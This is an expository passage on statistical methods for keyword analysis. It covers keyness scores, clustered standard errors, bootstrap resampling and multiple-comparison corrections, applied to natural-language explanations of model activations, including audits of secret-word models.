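Evert (2022), in *Measuring Keyness*, offers another way to combine the size of a difference with the evidence for it. The conservative log ratio (LRC) uses the smallest ratio that is still plausible given the data. It starts from the share of a word's occurrences that are in the target corpus, a / (a + b), and computes an exact confidence interval for that share. For a word that is more frequent in the target, the lower limit π⁻ then gives

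LRC = log₂ [ N₂ · π⁻ / (N₁ · (1 − π⁻)) ]

If the interval includes equal rates, the score is 0. For a word that is rarer in the target, the upper limit takes the place of π⁻. Evert also widens the interval according to the number of candidate words, which the list below takes to be 2,000:

- "Reward" has 33% of its occurrences in the target corpus, with a lower limit of 15%. That corresponds to a ratio of 1.8 and an LRC of 0.8.
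- "Oxford" has 100% in the target, but with only four occurrences the lower limit is 6%. Equal rates would put 9% there, so the LRC is 0.
- "Structured" also scores 0.

A fifth occurrence of "Oxford" in the target corpus would have raised its score above 0. LRC needs no replacement for zeros and no prior, and it ranks "Oxford" low because four occurrences are weak evidence when there are 2,000 candidates. But like G², it treats every occurrence as independent, so Evert recommends using document counts where they are suitable.

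### Text dispersion keyness

Egbert and Biber (2019), in *Incorporating text dispersion into keyword analyses*, object that the usual calculation treats a corpus as one long text, so its keywords are often frequent in only a few places and don't represent the whole. Their measure, text dispersion keyness, calculates G² from counts of texts instead of words. Here a and b are the numbers of texts that contain the word at least once, and c and d are the numbers that don't.

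In the example, suppose every explanation is 100 words long, so the target has 200 explanations and the reference has 2,000. The word counts don't determine how many explanations contain each word, and the table shows two possibilities for "reward" and "Oxford". In the reference corpus, each word appears at most once per explanation. G² needs all four terms here because a word can occur in most of the explanations.

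| Word | Target explanations | Reference explanations | G² | Difference in document frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "structured" | 160 | 1,500 | 2.6 | +5 points |
| "reward", once in each of 30 | 30 | 60 | 43.6 | +12 points |
| "reward", ten times in each of 3 | 3 | 60 | 1.7 | −1.5 points |
| "Oxford", once in each of 4 | 4 | 0 | 19.3 | +2 points |
| "Oxford", four times in 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.8 | +0.5 points |

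If all 30 occurrences of "reward" in the target are in three explanations, the word appears in a smaller share of explanations there than in the reference. Counting words would still give it a G² of 40.7 and a log ratio of 2.32. Document counts avoid this problem, but they don't correct for explanations that share a transcript.

The last column can itself be used to score words. Literary scholars call this measure Zeta, and John Burrows developed it to identify authors. It is easy to understand but favours common words, since a word that appears in 2% of explanations can't exceed the background by more than 2 percentage points. By this measure, "structured" scores higher than "Oxford" in both versions of the example.

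### How the measures perform in tests

Sönning tested 32 measures for finding verbs typical of academic writing. He took research articles and fiction from a large corpus of American English and divided them into 100 samples, each with about 260 texts of each kind. Every measure ranked 700 verbs in every sample. The benchmark was an existing list of academic vocabulary, which includes 223 of those verbs. Coverage is the share of these 223 verbs that a measure put in its top 223, and reliability is how similar its rankings were across the 100 samples.

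| Measure | Coverage | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon rank sum test | .75 | .93 |
| Difference in document frequency | .75 | .92 |
| Log-likelihood (G²) | .48 | .81 |

A random ranking would have a coverage of about .32, so G² was closer to chance than to the best measures. The Wilcoxon test ranks all texts by how often they use the word and checks whether the target texts tend to rank higher. Its simple descriptive counterpart is the probability that a random target text uses the word at a higher rate than a random reference text. This did equally well. If explanations are equally long and contain a word at most once, this probability, counting ties as half, is 50% plus half the difference in document frequency. The two best measures would therefore rank most words in short explanations in nearly the same order.

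Sönning was surprised that absolute differences did better than ratios. He suspects that the benchmark is partly responsible, since its compilers had also considered frequency and spread across texts, and absolute differences reward both. The task also calls for common, widespread words, whereas a researcher looking for a secret word may need to find one that appears in only 5% of explanations, against a background rate of 0.5%. Sönning did not test tf-idf or log-odds with a prior. His texts were around 5,000 words long, and he would like to see tests on much shorter ones.

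In *Exploring Measures of Distinctiveness*, Dudar and Schöch planted an artificial word in synthetic French novels, made by drawing words at random from real ones, so that they could control how often the word occurred and in how many segments. When the word occurred in only one segment of each corpus, and 10 times in the comparison corpus, G² ranked it first once it occurred 40 times in the target corpus. The ratio of frequencies ranked it first consistently only at 200 occurrences, because the top word in two random halves of the same text typically had a ratio between 10 and 18 by chance.

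G² detected the planted word sooner, but that is not much of an advantage, because a word confined to one segment of 5,000 words is a poor guide to a corpus of novels. When Dudar and Schöch kept the frequency at 1,000 in both corpora and spread the word more widely in the target, frequency measures did not detect the difference. Zeta and the rank sum test ranked the word first almost every time once it was in 100 segments, and tf-idf did so once it was in only ten.

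Gries (2025), in *Not just frequency*, compared the academic part of the Brown corpus, a collection of American English, with the rest. The top 50 words by G² included "of", "is" and "the", as well as "staining" and "bronchial", which occur 37 and 29 times, all in a single file. A measure of pure association, which ignores frequency, gave thousands of words a perfect score, among them "brucellosis" and "gyro-stabilized". Ranking by dispersion produced more useful words for academic writing, such as "results", "method" and "therefore".

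Gries concludes that keyness should not be reduced to a single number. He gives each word separate scores for its frequency in the target, its association with the target, and how evenly it is spread there compared with the reference. A researcher can then weight and combine the scores to suit the purpose. Separate scores are harder to read than a single ranking, but they would show that "reward" occurs in only three explanations, which a single score might hide.

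In *Comparing Comparisons*, Schöch (2024) reports that keywords chosen by dispersion were best at identifying the subgenre of French novels, especially when the list was short. Readers' judgements support the same conclusion more weakly. Annotators found lists from G² harder to interpret than lists from Zeta or a t-test, but they often disagreed about which words were relevant. For science fiction, 9 of the top 50 words from Zeta described the setting, compared with 3 from G².

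The best measure also depends on what counts as a good keyword. *Introducing and comparing two techniques for key lexical bundles* (2025) compared text dispersion keyness with a method based on average frequency per text, using both to find recurring word sequences. The average-frequency method found more sequences that were widespread in the target corpus, while text dispersion keyness found more that clearly set the target corpus apart from the reference corpus.

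### Choosing a measure

The table matches common purposes with measures. All of them except tf-idf work with document counts alone.

| Purpose | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether luck could explain a difference | G², or Fisher's exact test for very small counts | Trivial differences become significant with enough text |
| Stating how much more frequent a word is | Log ratio, together with both counts | Unstable for rare words and undefined for zeros |
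| Ranking an open vocabulary that includes rare words | Conservative log ratio, or log-odds with an informative prior | Can miss real but very rare words; log-odds also depends on the prior |
| Describing what is typical of a whole set of explanations | Difference in document frequency | Favours common words |
| Finding explanations that match a search | Tf-idf | No comparison with a reference corpus |

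*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, combines two measures. It uses the ratio of two document frequencies to describe associations and G² to filter out unreliable ones. For example, 81.5% of papers on machine translation report a metric called BLEU, 2.6 times the rate in other papers. This combination would also work well for explanations, because the ratio and the two rates are easy to understand. Evert warns that such a filter does little to correct the ratio's bias toward rare words, so the conservative log ratio is safer for an open-vocabulary ranking.

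The twenty secret-word models could settle some of this for explanations. A researcher could rank the same vocabulary by every measure for each model and compare where the secret word ranks. This would test the measures on short texts where the target word is often rare.

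## Estimating sampling error when explanations are not independent

Most keyness scores treat each word, or at best each explanation, as independent evidence. But explanations that share an activation, a transcript or a model tend to use the same words for that reason alone, so error estimates must account for this.

### Levels of variation

A word count can change when the measurement is repeated. The explainer samples its text at random, so the same activation gets a new explanation each time. Activations also vary across the tokens of a transcript, and different prompts produce different transcripts. Even on the same text, activations differ between fine-tuned models and between training runs of one model with different random seeds.

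An error estimate covers only the levels at which the researcher drew more than one example. The claim determines which levels those need to be:

| Claim | Independent unit |
|---|---|
| The explainer tends to use this word for this activation | One explanation of that activation |
| The word is common in explanations of this kind of transcript | One transcript |
| The explainer can recover secret words from models fine-tuned in this way | One fine-tuned model |
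| A new training method improves the explainer | One training run, tested on several models |

Some choices have an effect that more sampling does not reduce. For language models that label or rate text, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates such effects from the variation across items, prompt wordings and runs, which averaging over more of each reduces. The effects of the model and the temperature remain until someone repeats the work with other models and temperatures. Even ten thousand explanations from one explainer at temperature 1 therefore don't show what another explainer would write. The paper recommends reporting the effects of model and temperature separately, next to the main estimate.

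How much each level contributes to the variance depends on the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) collected 12,000 answers to prompts asking for new uses for plastic bottles. Differences between answers from the same model to the same prompt made up 10.6 to 33.7% of the variance, and collecting more answers to the same prompt would have averaged out only that part.

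### One activation

The simplest claim concerns a single activation. Its explanations are independent, so the number of hits follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. With n explanations and an observed hit rate p̂, the Wilson interval for the true rate is

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It contains every true rate that would put the observed count within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected one. For 6 hits in 20 explanations, the interval goes from about 15% to 52%. At a true rate of 52%, for instance, the researcher would expect 10.4 hits with a standard deviation of 2.2, and 6 is just about close enough. Ten times as many explanations with the same hit rate would narrow the interval to between 24% and 37%.

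If none of the 20 explanations contains the word, the true rate can still be substantial. At a rate of 14%, all 20 would lack the word with probability 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. A word missing from 20 explanations may therefore still appear in one out of seven. (The two-sided Wilson interval goes slightly higher, to 16%.)

The more familiar interval, p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, relies on a normal approximation. For 6 hits in 20 it gives a tolerable 10% to 50%, but for 0 hits its width is zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the explainer never uses the word. *Position* (Bowyer et al., 2025) advises against this approximation for language model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. One of its examples is a tool-use benchmark with only 20 questions.

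### Many activations with several explanations each

Now suppose that a researcher wants the average rate across a population of activations and draws m of them at random, with K explanations each. Activation i has its own rate pᵢ, and the average of these rates is p. Whether a random explanation contains the word is a yes-or-no outcome with variance p(1 − p), which has two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

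The first part is the difference between activations and the second is the randomness of the explainer. Let r be the share of the first part:

r = Var(pᵢ) / [ p(1 − p) ]

The quantity r is also the correlation between two explanations of the same activation. It is 0 if every activation has the same rate, and 1 if the word appears in all explanations of some activations and in none of the others.

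Averaging over the sample divides the first part by m, because the researcher drew only m activations, and the second part by mK, because there are mK explanations. The variance of the estimated rate is therefore

Var = p(1 − p) · [ r/m + (1 − r)/(mK) ] = [ p(1 − p) / (mK) ] · [ 1 + (K − 1)r ]

If the mK explanations were independent, the variance would be p(1 − p)/(mK). The remaining factor, 1 + (K − 1)r, is the design effect. Dividing mK by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent explanations that would provide the same precision.

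With 50 activations, 20 explanations each and r = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 1,000 explanations give about as much information as 95 independent ones. If 30% of them contain the word, treating them as independent gives an interval of roughly 27% to 33%, while the correct interval is about 21% to 39%.

The table shows the effective sample size for 1,000 explanations divided up in different ways.

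| Activations × explanations of each | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 × 2 | 909 | 667 | 526 |
| 200 × 5 | 714 | 333 | 217 |
| 50 × 20 | 345 | 95 | 55 |
| 10 × 100 | 92 | 20 | 11 |

As K grows, the effective sample size rises toward a limit of m/r. For 50 activations and r = 0.5, the limit is 100, so going from 20 to 20,000 explanations per activation would add about five to the effective sample size.

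Published values of r for related tasks are high. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged the same items ten times. The correlation between repeated judgements was 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found values of 0.59 to 0.95 for repeated runs of a coding benchmark. Explanations vary more in wording than yes-or-no judgements do, so r may well be lower for many words and will certainly differ from word to word.

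It is easy to estimate r from a pilot sample with two explanations per activation. Let P₂ be the share of activations for which both contain the word. Then

r = (P₂ − p²) / [ p(1 − p) ]

If 10% of explanations contain the word, and both explanations contain it for 4% of activations, r is (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.09, or one third.

### More activations or more explanations

For a claim about a population, new activations are the better purchase whenever they cost about as much as new explanations. If obtaining an activation costs A and generating an explanation costs E, the most precise result for a given budget comes from

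K = √[ (A/E) · (1 − r)/r ]

When r = 0.5 and collecting an activation takes as much compute as generating an explanation, K is 1. If each activation requires a long agent run that takes as much compute as 100 explanations, K is 10. Sampling more explanations per activation also makes sense when r is close to 0, and it is the only option when the claim is about one particular activation.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through the same trade-off for test questions. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions, r is one third. Sampling two answers per question instead of one then reduces the variance by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many answers are sampled.

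Miller also describes a way to reach that limit without sampling. If the answer is a single token, the researcher can read its probability directly from the model. This would work for an activation oracle that answers yes or no, but hardly for an NLA explanation, which runs to paragraphs.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the randomness. Suppose an oracle's probability of answering "yes" is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across activations. At temperature 0 it always gives the more probable answer, so every rate becomes either 0 or 100%. The variation between answers to the same question disappears, but the variance between activations triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The average can also change. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 33% and 100%, the average is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0.

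### Tokens in a transcript

The design effect also applies to larger clusters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked explanations at 50 tokens in each of 50 ordinary coding transcripts for suspicion of a test. If two explanations from the same transcript have a correlation of 0.1, the 2,500 explanations are equivalent to 424 independent ones. If the correlation is 0.3, they are equivalent to 159. Explaining more tokens per transcript can help find a short passage but adds little information about transcripts in general.

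A researcher can avoid estimating r by counting whole transcripts. The grader flagged 2 of the 50, which gives a Wilson interval of about 1% to 13%.

This works only if the published numbers count prompts and responses separately. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a case from the Claude 2 documentation, in which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts. Four prompts led to at least one response that counted as more harmful than a fixed refusal, so the rate per prompt has an interval of 0.33 to 3.09%. But the rate per response, which matters more to users, can't be calculated, because those four prompts could have produced anywhere from 4 to 20 such responses out of 1,640.

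The same paper warns that putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula is only an approximation. A beta-binomial model is more rigorous. It gives each cluster its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and estimates the average rate and r together.

### Twenty prompts but only one activation

The most extreme clusters consist of exact copies. Blasi Núñez and colleagues put the same instructions before every prompt they gave their secret-word models, so at each token before the user's prompt, twenty prompts yielded the same vector.

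Suppose the explanations at such a position name the secret word for all twenty prompts. Twenty successes in twenty independent trials would give a Wilson interval of 84 to 100%, but that interval would be right only if the prompts had produced twenty different vectors. Because they all produced the same vector, they provide only one trial of how reliably the explainer recovers secret words. One success in one trial is compatible with any rate above about 21%.

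Blasi Núñez and colleagues explain the all-or-nothing hit rates at these positions in the same way. Each rate is the chance that at least one of four explanations of a single vector names the word, so if half of all explanations of that vector name it, about 94% of prompts will be hits. At the tokens of the user's prompt, where the vectors differ between prompts, hit rates were lower, mostly below 30%, but far fewer models had a rate of zero.

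In its training experiments, the group generated one explanation at temperature 0 for each of 140 prompts. At positions before the user's prompt, this amounts to making 140 copies of one explanation. Average hit rates at these positions fluctuated strongly between checkpoints, while those within the user's prompt changed smoothly.

The training data for Gemma 3 12B had the same problem. Its 840 secret-word examples came from 140 prompts and six models, but all were taken from one position before the prompt, so they contained only six different vectors, one per model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues acknowledge that this left Gemma with much less data than Qwen2.5-7B, and this may be one reason Gemma improved less.

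These positions are still useful because they had the highest hit rates for most of the models, and an auditor can read them without designing a prompt. When a word was missing at one of them, it usually appeared at another, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest inspecting several. Their sample of twenty secret-word models supports a claim about such models in general far better than twenty copies of a vector would. The later test set had only seven models. Recovery improved substantially for five of them with Qwen2.5-7B, and the Wilson interval for that proportion is 36 to 92%.

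The safeguard is simple: compare the activations before counting anything, and report how many different ones there are.

### Words that come in bursts

Linguists have long known that words cluster in texts. Church and Gale (1995), in *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)*, compared two words in 85,432 Associated Press news stories. "Somewhat" occurs 1,013 times and "boycott" 1,009 times. If each occurrence were in a random story, each word would appear in just over 1,000 stories. "Somewhat" appears in 979, but "boycott" appears in only 676, because the word tends to recur in a story about a boycott.

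This tendency, called burstiness, makes word frequencies less certain than they look. The number of times "boycott" occurs per story has a variance of 0.027, compared with 0.012 for a word scattered at random. The standard error of its frequency is therefore about 1.5 times what it would be if words occurred independently. For "somewhat", with a variance of 0.013, the difference is negligible.

*Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* (Church, 2000), a later study of the same news agency's stories, found that a story from 1990 or 1991 had about a 0.6% chance of mentioning Noriega, the deposed ruler of Panama. Once a story had mentioned him, the chance of a second mention was about 75%. "Kennedy" and "except" were about equally common in the 1990 stories, but when "Kennedy" appeared in the first half of a story, it appeared in the second half 27% of the time, compared with 5% for "except".

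Church and Gale conclude that bursty words make good keywords because their use depends on what a text is about. In a keyword summary, this means that the words a researcher most wants to find also have the largest hidden sampling errors. For example, "format" may appear at a similar rate in explanations of every transcript, while "rabbit" appears in explanations of many tokens in one transcript and nowhere else. Document frequency doesn't correct for this clustering.

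### What happens when a test ignores clusters

*Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) shows how misleading a test can be when it ignores that words from the same text are not independent. In British fiction, male authors use the name "Matilda" 57 times per million words and female authors 20 times. The chi-squared and log-likelihood (G²) tests both give this difference a p-value below 0.0001. But only 5 of the 409 texts contain the name, and a single text accounts for all 408 uses by male authors. A test that resamples whole texts gives a p-value of 0.78, so there is no evidence that men prefer the name.

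To find out how common such errors are, the group randomly split 400 texts into two corpora 500 times and tested 3,302 words each time. Any difference between two random halves is due to chance, so a valid test should give a p-value below 0.1 in 10% of the splits, below 0.5 in 50%, and so on. The log-likelihood test's p-values clearly deviated from this pattern for 65% of words, including the most frequent and most evenly spread ones. The chi-squared test failed for 57.6% of words, while the Wilcoxon rank sum test and the test that resamples texts each failed for only 3.6%, all of them rare or unevenly spread words.

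When the group randomly divided individual words rather than whole texts, the log-likelihood test gave p-values that were too low for only 3.9% of words. The test's formula is therefore fine, and the errors in the first experiment came from words clustering in texts.

A stricter threshold would not solve the problem, because the error differs from word to word and so changes how the words rank. In the comparison of male and female authors, men also used "I", "back", "down", "out" and "up" significantly more often according to the chi-squared test. Lijffijt and colleagues point out that someone could easily mistake the last four for evidence of men's interest in physical space. None of the five differences was significant when they resampled texts and corrected for the number of words tested.

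Lijffijt and colleagues agree with Kilgarriff that words in a text aren't independent, but they think significance tests still work if their assumptions are credible, for example if they treat texts as independent. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests*, likewise considers uneven distribution the more serious problem and notes that keyness studies routinely ignore it. For explanations, the independent texts are usually the transcripts.

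### Clustered standard errors

Miller brought the standard correction from the social sciences to the evaluation of language models. For a keyword count, let s be 1 if an explanation contains the word and 0 otherwise, let s̄ be the average over all n explanations, and let c stand for a cluster. Then

clustered standard error = (1/n) · √( Σ_c [ Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) ]² )

The researcher subtracts the average from each explanation's score, adds up the differences within each cluster, squares these sums, and adds the squares. If hits and misses are mixed evenly within clusters, the differences mostly cancel out and each cluster's sum stays small.

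For example, with 50 activations and 20 explanations each, the word might appear in every explanation of 15 activations and in none for the other 35. The average is then 0.3. Deviations from that average sum to 20 × 0.7 = 14 for each of the 15 activations and 20 × (−0.3) = −6 for each of the other 35. The squares of these sums add up to 15 × 196 + 35 × 36 = 4,200, so the standard error is √4,200 / 1,000, or 6.5 percentage points. Treating the explanations as independent would give 1.4 points.

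Miller's real examples include MGSM, a test that asks the same maths questions in several languages, where the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. For DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the ratio was 3.05, which gives a design effect of 9.3 (3.05²).

*evalci* (2026) is a software library that implements clustered errors and paired comparisons for model evaluations. It notes that one model's score can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. The library takes a table with one row per item, and a researcher could store keyword hits in the same format.

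### The cluster bootstrap

Miller considers resampling unnecessary for simple averages over many questions, but allows it for complicated measures or sampling schemes. Lift and log ratio are complicated enough, because both divide one estimated rate by another. The cluster bootstrap estimates their error by repeating the analysis on artificial samples of whole clusters:

1. Choose the cluster according to the claim, for instance the transcript.
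2. Draw as many transcripts from the target corpus as it contains, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Include all explanations of each transcript drawn. If the transcript came up twice, include them twice.
4. Do the same for the reference corpus.
5. Calculate the word's score from the two artificial corpora.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

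If both corpora cover the same transcripts, as when two models read the same text, the researcher should draw one sample of transcripts and use it for both corpora. This preserves the pairing and usually narrows the interval, because a transcript that makes a word likely for one model tends to do so for the other. If the two models' rates have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5 across transcripts, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

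To get a p-value, Lijffijt and colleagues count how often the word is more frequent in the artificial reference corpus than in the artificial target corpus, with ties counting as half. If this share is q and there are B repetitions, then

p = [ 2 · min(q, 1 − q) · B + 1 ] / (B + 1)

The added ones prevent a p-value of exactly zero, which a limited number of repetitions could never justify.

The method penalizes words that come from very few transcripts. If a word occurs in only one of 50 transcripts, 36% of the artificial corpora will lack it. If it occurs in three, 4.5% will lack it, so the 95% interval for its frequency still includes zero. The interval excludes zero only if the word occurs in at least four transcripts, even if hundreds of explanations contain it.

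But the bootstrap only resamples transcripts the researcher collected, so a word that appears in none of the 50 has a frequency of zero in every artificial corpus. Here it is more informative to apply the calculation from the single activation to transcripts, which shows that up to 5.8% of transcripts could still involve the word. With five transcripts, as in the counts of language references for Claude Opus 4.6, the limit would be 45%. Five transcripts also allow only 126 different resamples, too few for a trustworthy interval.

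### Resampling along two factors

Clusters can overlap. When twenty models each receive the same twenty prompts, explanations can be alike because they share a model or because they share a prompt. Grouping them by only one of these ignores the similarity that comes from the other.

With M models, P prompts and one explanation for each combination, the variance of the average is

Var = V_model/M + V_prompt/P + V_rest/(MP)

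where the three V terms are the parts of the total variance that come from models, from prompts and from everything else. Suppose that models account for half of the variance, prompts for a tenth and the rest for two fifths. With twenty of each, the 400 explanations are worth only about 32 independent ones. Doubling the number of prompts would raise this to about 36, but doubling the number of models would raise it to about 55.

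The bootstrap for this design separately draws twenty models and twenty prompts, each with replacement. It keeps every combination, so if a model is drawn twice and a prompt three times, their explanation appears six times. Owen (2007) called this the pigeonhole bootstrap. Torrielli and colleagues used it to check their ranking of confidence methods for oracles, resampling secret words, prompts and questions together.

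Resampling works poorly for a factor with very few values. Three wordings of a question, for example, allow only ten different resamples, and there is no reason to think that three wordings represent all possible ones. Reporting the word's frequency for each wording is more informative.

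## Choosing which words go on the list

A confidence interval for a word has its stated accuracy only if the researcher picked the word before seeing the data. In most keyword summaries, the researcher instead scores thousands of words and publishes the highest-scoring ones.

### Why luck collects at the top

Suppose the explainer uses 5,000 different words, all of them truly equally frequent in the target and reference corpora. If the researcher tests each word at the 5% level, about 250 will pass by chance. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to estimate about 5 false positives from 100 tests. Better standard errors don't help, because even a perfect test at this level passes one background word in twenty.

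Ranking the words makes the problem harder to see. If 5,000 words had independent z-scores produced by chance alone, the highest would typically be about 3.6 and the tenth highest about 2.9. The top ten words would then all have p-values below about 0.004, and a reader who saw only those ten could not tell that they ranked highly by chance.

Which words reach the top by chance depends on the score used to rank them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes two scores that failed when matching sparse autoencoder features to tokens. The first ranked features by how often they were active, and returned features whose top token was "the". The second divided a token's rate when the feature was active by its overall rate. It failed for rare tokens because a feature that is active on every occurrence of a token gets the same ratio whether the token occurs twice or two hundred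 times. This ratio has the same problem with words in explanations. If 100 of 2,000 explanations are in the target corpus, every word found only there has a rate 20 times its rate in the whole collection, even if it occurs once.

The remedy in that work was to require at least 60 occurrences. A minimum also reduces the number of tests. If only 1,200 of the 5,000 words occur in four or more transcripts, the expected number of false entries falls from 250 to 60. The minimum has to apply to both corpora combined, because applying it to the target corpus alone would bias the list towards words that happen to be frequent there.

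### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. *What Were You Thinking?* (2025), a study of why programmers restructure code, ran 574 tests and required a p-value below 0.05 / 574, or 0.000087. Testing 5,000 words at the same significance level would lower the threshold to 0.00001. The correction keeps the probability that the list contains any false entry (the family-wise error rate) at 5% or less.

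A threshold that low excludes many words with real but modest differences. It also requires a lot of computing, because a p-value from a cluster bootstrap with B repetitions can't be smaller than 1 / (B + 1), so reaching 0.00001 takes at least 99,999 repetitions. Holm's version is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 5,000, the next with 0.05 / 4,999, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With so many words, the list is rarely much longer.

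The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates some false entries in exchange for a longer list. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false entries among the words on the list. For m words and a target rate q, the steps are:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank i with i · q / m.
3. Find the last rank at which the p-value is at or below this threshold.
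4. Put that word and every word ranked above it on the list.

Here are ten invented p-values with q = 5%:

| Rank | Word | p-value | Threshold | Estimated false share if the list ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "rabbit" | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.4% |
| 2 | "carrot" | 0.003 | 0.010 | 1.5% |
| 3 | "rhyme" | 0.016 | 0.015 | 5.3% |
| 4 | "couplet" | 0.018 | 0.020 | 4.5% |
| 5 | "hop" | 0.031 | 0.025 | 6.2% |
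| 6 | "garden" | 0.044 | 0.030 | 7.3% |
| 7 | "verse" | 0.12 | 0.035 | 17% |
| 8 | "tone" | 0.35 | 0.040 | 44% |
| 9 | "format" | 0.58 | 0.045 | 64% |
| 10 | "structured" | 0.81 | 0.050 | 81% |

Without any correction, six words pass. Bonferroni and Holm both keep two, and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four. The Benjamini–Hochberg list includes "rhyme", which misses its own threshold, because "couplet", one rank lower, meets its threshold.

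The last column shows why the rule works. If all ten were background words, a cutoff of 0.018 would let through 10 × 0.018 = 0.18 words on average. Four words pass at that cutoff, so the estimated false share is 0.18 / 4, or 4.5%. Extending the list to "hop" would raise that share to 6.2%.

The false discovery rate applies to the list as a whole. A list of 60 words at a 5% rate contains about three false ones on average, but a researcher who writes only about the three most surprising words may well have picked those. *Talent or Luck?* (2025), on bias in how language models explain success and failure, bases its claims on Benjamini–Hochberg and adds Holm as a stricter check, which fewer findings pass. A keyword list could mark the words that pass both tests.

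Each correction also depends on which tests the researcher groups together. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) scores words in language-model outputs by log-odds, applies Benjamini–Hochberg within each comparison and reports only the words that survive. It doesn't correct across its nine domains and several models, so it treats patterns across domains as descriptive. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) made 720 comparisons between personas, of which five were significant. Two remained after a Bonferroni correction that counted only the pairs within each group of personas. Correcting for all 720 would have been stricter. A researcher who scores 5,000 words in the explanations from each of twenty models, makes a separate keyword list for each model, and then discusses the most striking word from any list has searched 100,000 scores.

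### Correlated words

Words in explanations are far from independent. An explanation that mentions a rabbit, for example, is more likely to mention a carrot. The Bonferroni correction remains valid however the words are related, but it becomes stricter than necessary when they are positively correlated, as *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes of its own 21 tests. In the extreme case where ten words always occur together, Bonferroni corrects for ten tests although there is effectively only one.

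Benjamini–Hochberg keeps its guarantee for independent tests and for a common form of positive correlation. To keep the guarantee under any correlation, the researcher can divide q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For 5,000 words this sum is about 9.1, so a q of 5% becomes 0.55%.

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over many studies. Suppose the target corpus happens to include a transcript about a boat trip and the reference corpus doesn't. "Harbour", "sail" and "deck" then tend to get onto the list together or not at all. The false discovery rate can therefore be 5% even if most lists have no false entries and a few have dozens.

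### Shuffling whole transcripts

A permutation test takes correlations into account by measuring how high the best score gets when the labels "target" and "reference" mean nothing:

1. Score every word on the real data.
2. Shuffle the labels among the transcripts, keeping all explanations of a transcript together and the number of transcripts in each corpus the same.
3. Score every word again and write down only the largest score.
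4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. For each word, count how many of the B largest scores are at least as high as the word's real score.

As in the test with randomized networks, the corrected p-value is (1 + count) / (1 + B). For example, if a word scores 4.5 and the largest score reaches 4.5 in 30 of 999 shuffles, its p-value is 31 / 1,000, or 0.031. If the two corpora don't really differ, a list of all words with p-values up to 0.05 has about a 5% chance of containing any false entry. Bonferroni also controls this error, but here the threshold adapts to the data. If many words rise and fall together, there are fewer separate chances for a high score, so the largest scores are lower and more words that really differ pass.

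The shuffle has to move all of a transcript's explanations together, because shuffling them individually would ignore the clusters. If two models read the same texts, the shuffle should instead swap the model labels within each text to preserve the pairing.

With few transcripts, the test can't produce small p-values. Five target and five reference transcripts allow 252 different labellings, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.4%. With three of each, there are only 20 labellings, and the smallest possible p-value is 5%.

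The score also has to be comparable across words, which rules out the log ratio. A word that occurs in only one transcript gets a very large log ratio in every shuffle that puts that transcript in the target corpus. With hundreds of such words, almost every shuffle would have a maximum score too large for any common word to exceed. Dividing each word's difference by its clustered standard error, and requiring each word to appear in a minimum number of transcripts, largely avoids this problem.

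A permutation test can also show whether two corpora differ at all, before anyone looks for particular words. In *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025) sorted 200 econometrics abstracts into two groups according to one researcher's interests. They showed a language model half of the abstracts with their group labels and had it guess the labels of the rest. It was right 86% of the time, compared with 71% for always guessing the larger group, and none of 10,000 shuffles of the labels produced a bigger improvement. Such a result doesn't support claims about individual words. *You've Changed* (2025) compares many features of text to detect whether someone has modified a language model, and it likewise concludes from a positive test only that the model changed in at least one aspect.

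### Why selected words look stronger than they are

A word that passes a test can be truly more frequent in the target corpus and still have an exaggerated score. Suppose a word is twice as frequent there, so its true log ratio is 1, and the standard error of the estimate is 0.5. To pass at the 5% level, the estimate must be at least 0.98. This happens about half the time, and the passing estimates average 1.39, which would make the word 2.6 times as frequent.

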